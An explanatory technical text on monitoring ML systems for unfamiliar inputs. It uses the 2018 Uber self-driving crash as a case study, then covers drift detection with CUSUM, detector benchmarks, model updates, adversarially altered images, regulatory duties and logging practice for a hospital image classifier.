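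On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

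| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, changing several times | Stationary, or along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
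| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised; braking held back for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Audible alert and a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman early, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and the usual behaviour of its class, but discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. After each change, it treated her as a new, stationary object even though she was moving. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

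The one-second pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required very hard braking. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had added it to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

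#### What an OOD detector could have changed

The software already had a label for unknown objects, which was similar to an OOD flag. It gave the woman this label several times, starting 5.2 seconds before impact. But it treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so an OOD detector connected to the same rule would not have changed the car's response.

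A flag could have helped if the car had responded by braking immediately. Based on the software's braking limits, the car had to start braking roughly two seconds before impact, or slightly earlier, to stop in time. A flag at 5.2 seconds, or even at 2.6, would have been early enough. A flag at 1.5 seconds would have been too late for the car to stop, but slowing down might still have given the woman time to get clear.

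A detector might not have flagged her at all. A person pushing a bicycle is a fairly common sight, and a detector that scores one frame at a time might have accepted every frame. The changing labels were probably a clearer warning, because there is little reason to trust any of a classifier's labels for an object when they change from vehicle to unknown to bicycle within three seconds.

Either warning would also have caused false alarms. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, so even one needless stop per trip would have meant about 50,000 needless stops.

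#### The missing backups

The car had a fallback, Volvo's own emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it while driving the car. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but in a track test by Thatcham Research, the car also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down significantly.

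The human backup also failed. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video from inside the cars. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding. It also cited research showing that people are worse at noticing automation failures when those failures are rarer.

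After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. It also removed the pause, left Volvo's braking on, restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sends an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported that removing the pause caused no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

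### Looking for gradual drift

A detector that scores each input separately can miss a slow change that affects all of them. Suppose an ageing scanner lamp raises every score by half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the false-flag rate rises from 2% to 6%, and a slide with 5,000 cell images produces about 300 flags instead of 100. A daily count of flags would reveal the change.

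The cumulative sum (CUSUM) method detects small changes that persist. It keeps a running total:

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is today's value, $\nu$ is the normal value and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the hospital normally flags 2% of images, sets $k$ to 0.5 percentage points and sounds an alarm when the total reaches 2. One day at 4% raises the total to 1.5, and three normal days bring it back to zero. Four days in a row at 3% add 0.5 each and trigger the alarm. A lower alarm limit would catch drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

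Changes in the correct labels don't show up in the scores, so the hospital has to label a random sample of ordinary images at regular intervals to catch them.

### Measuring the delay

AUROC doesn't measure how soon a detector raises an alarm. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) measured both AUROC and this delay in *OOD-RL-Bench*. They used a program that had learned by trial and error to land a simulated spacecraft. A third of the way through each run, they introduced one of nine faults, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or a gradual change in how the craft moved. That left 334 steps, so a detector that never raised an alarm got a delay of 334.

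| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM (error in predicting the next state) | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features (statistics of recent readings) | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM had the best AUROC of the eight detectors tested but took the longest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data, so many clearly elevated scores stayed below it. On the gradual change, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.87 and a mean delay of 326 steps, so it seldom raised an alarm before the run ended. The time-series detector had a lower AUROC of 0.80 but a delay of only 81 steps.

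These delays don't show which detector is inherently faster, because PEDM used a stricter threshold than most of the others and would have been quicker with a lower one. Some early alarms may also have been luck. On one fault, CUSUM was the fastest detector even though its AUROC was 0.47, which is worse than guessing. An operator should set every detector to the same false-alarm rate before comparing delays.

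CUSUM did not have the best AUROC even on the gradual change, the kind of problem it was designed for. Part of the difficulty is that scores can rise over time without any fault. On fault-free runs, one detector separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.81. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each faulty step with the same step of a fault-free run. The hospital could similarly compare Mondays with earlier Mondays if its mix of cases varies over the week. These results all come from one simulated task, so the ranking may not carry over to other systems.

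### After a model update

After an update, as after any retraining, staff have to refit the detector and reset its threshold. An update can also change what the detector should flag. Once the hospital has trained the classifier on a new tumour type, the detector should stop flagging images of that type. Staff then have to add such images to the calibration set and the ID test set, and remove them from the OOD test set and any outliers used in training.

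Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, tested more than 450 combinations of updating methods and detectors. They trained a small network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 stages. At each stage, the classes learned so far counted as ID and the later ones as OOD. Simple scores such as MSP, MaxLogit and energy were the most reliable, while Mahalanobis distance did much worse with almost every updating method.

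The poor result for Mahalanobis distance may come partly from how the team updated it. After each stage, they added statistics for the new classes without recomputing those for the old ones, although training had changed the old classes' features. The hospital can avoid this by keeping its training images and running all of them through the updated network.

Keeping the images also allows full retraining, which worked far better than incremental updates. Over ten stages, a network retrained each time on all the data so far reached a final accuracy of about 70%, and MSP had an AUROC of 0.74. A method that kept only 2,000 old images reached 34% and 0.65. Adding outlier exposure to that method raised AUROC to 0.72 and hardly changed accuracy averaged over the stages.

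A more accurate updated model isn't always better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, either. In the ten-stage test, one method had an average accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 0.58, while another had an average accuracy of 46% and an AUROC of 0.61. The hospital should measure both accuracy and AUROC after every update.

### Images altered to mislead the classifier

Someone can also change an image slightly so that it looks normal to a person but the classifier gets it wrong. A detector that relies on one signal may miss such an image if the change leaves that signal intact. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals: energy, how close the classifier is to changing its answer, and how much its output changes when the image is flipped or cropped.

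In a test of ten ways of altering images, TriScore had a higher mean AUROC than 15 other detectors on all four classifiers, but its scores were only 0.62 to 0.72. To catch 95% of the altered images, it would have had to flag 71% to 89% of ordinary ones, depending on the classifier. On standard OOD sets, seven of the other detectors did better on average.

The alterations in this test targeted only the classifier. Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore is not robust against someone who also targets the detector. The hospital still needs to control who can submit or change images.

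### Legal duties and advice

Most of the EU AI Act's binding requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Another law firm, VdA, says the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products, so the later date would probably apply to the mitosis classifier if it is sold as a medical device.

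The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to build in automatic logging and a way for people to override or stop the system, and to monitor it after sale. Organisations that use such a system must also monitor it and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An OOD detector could help with the duties on robustness and human oversight, though the Act doesn't specifically require one.

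The other main documents are advisory. EASA's guidance on machine learning describes what the agency expects of aviation developers, including that they define operating conditions, but is not itself law. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, covers data quality, testing and design measures that limit the effects of an AI component's failures. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

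Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on AI in medical devices is also non-binding, but following it can lead to binding commitments. A manufacturer can ask the agency to authorise a plan for changing a model and testing the changes, and can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. For a classifier with an OOD detector, it would make sense for the plan to cover refitting the detector and resetting its threshold.

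Uber tested its automated vehicles under weak rules. Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and Arizona didn't require a safety application for tests with an operator on board. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory and having experts review an application before each permit is issued, but it can't impose its recommendations.

### What to log and review

For every input, the hospital should log:

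- the time, the scanner and a link to the stored image
- the versions of the classifier, detector and calibration set
- the classifier's answer, the detector's score and the threshold
- the response to any flag, with the times when it started and finished
- the reviewer's decision, including any override.

Staff should then review these records on a schedule that suits the workload, for example:

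- **Every day:** the share of images flagged on each scanner, the CUSUM total and any images without a score.
- **Every week:** the waiting time for reviews, and how many of the planted test images the reviewers caught.
- **Every month:** a labelled random sample of unflagged images, to look for missed OOD inputs and wrong answers, and the share of flags that were correct.
- **Before switching to an updated model:** the results of the old and new versions on the same images, each with its own detector and threshold.
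- **After an error that harmed a patient or nearly did:** the full timeline, from the first unusual score to the end of the response.
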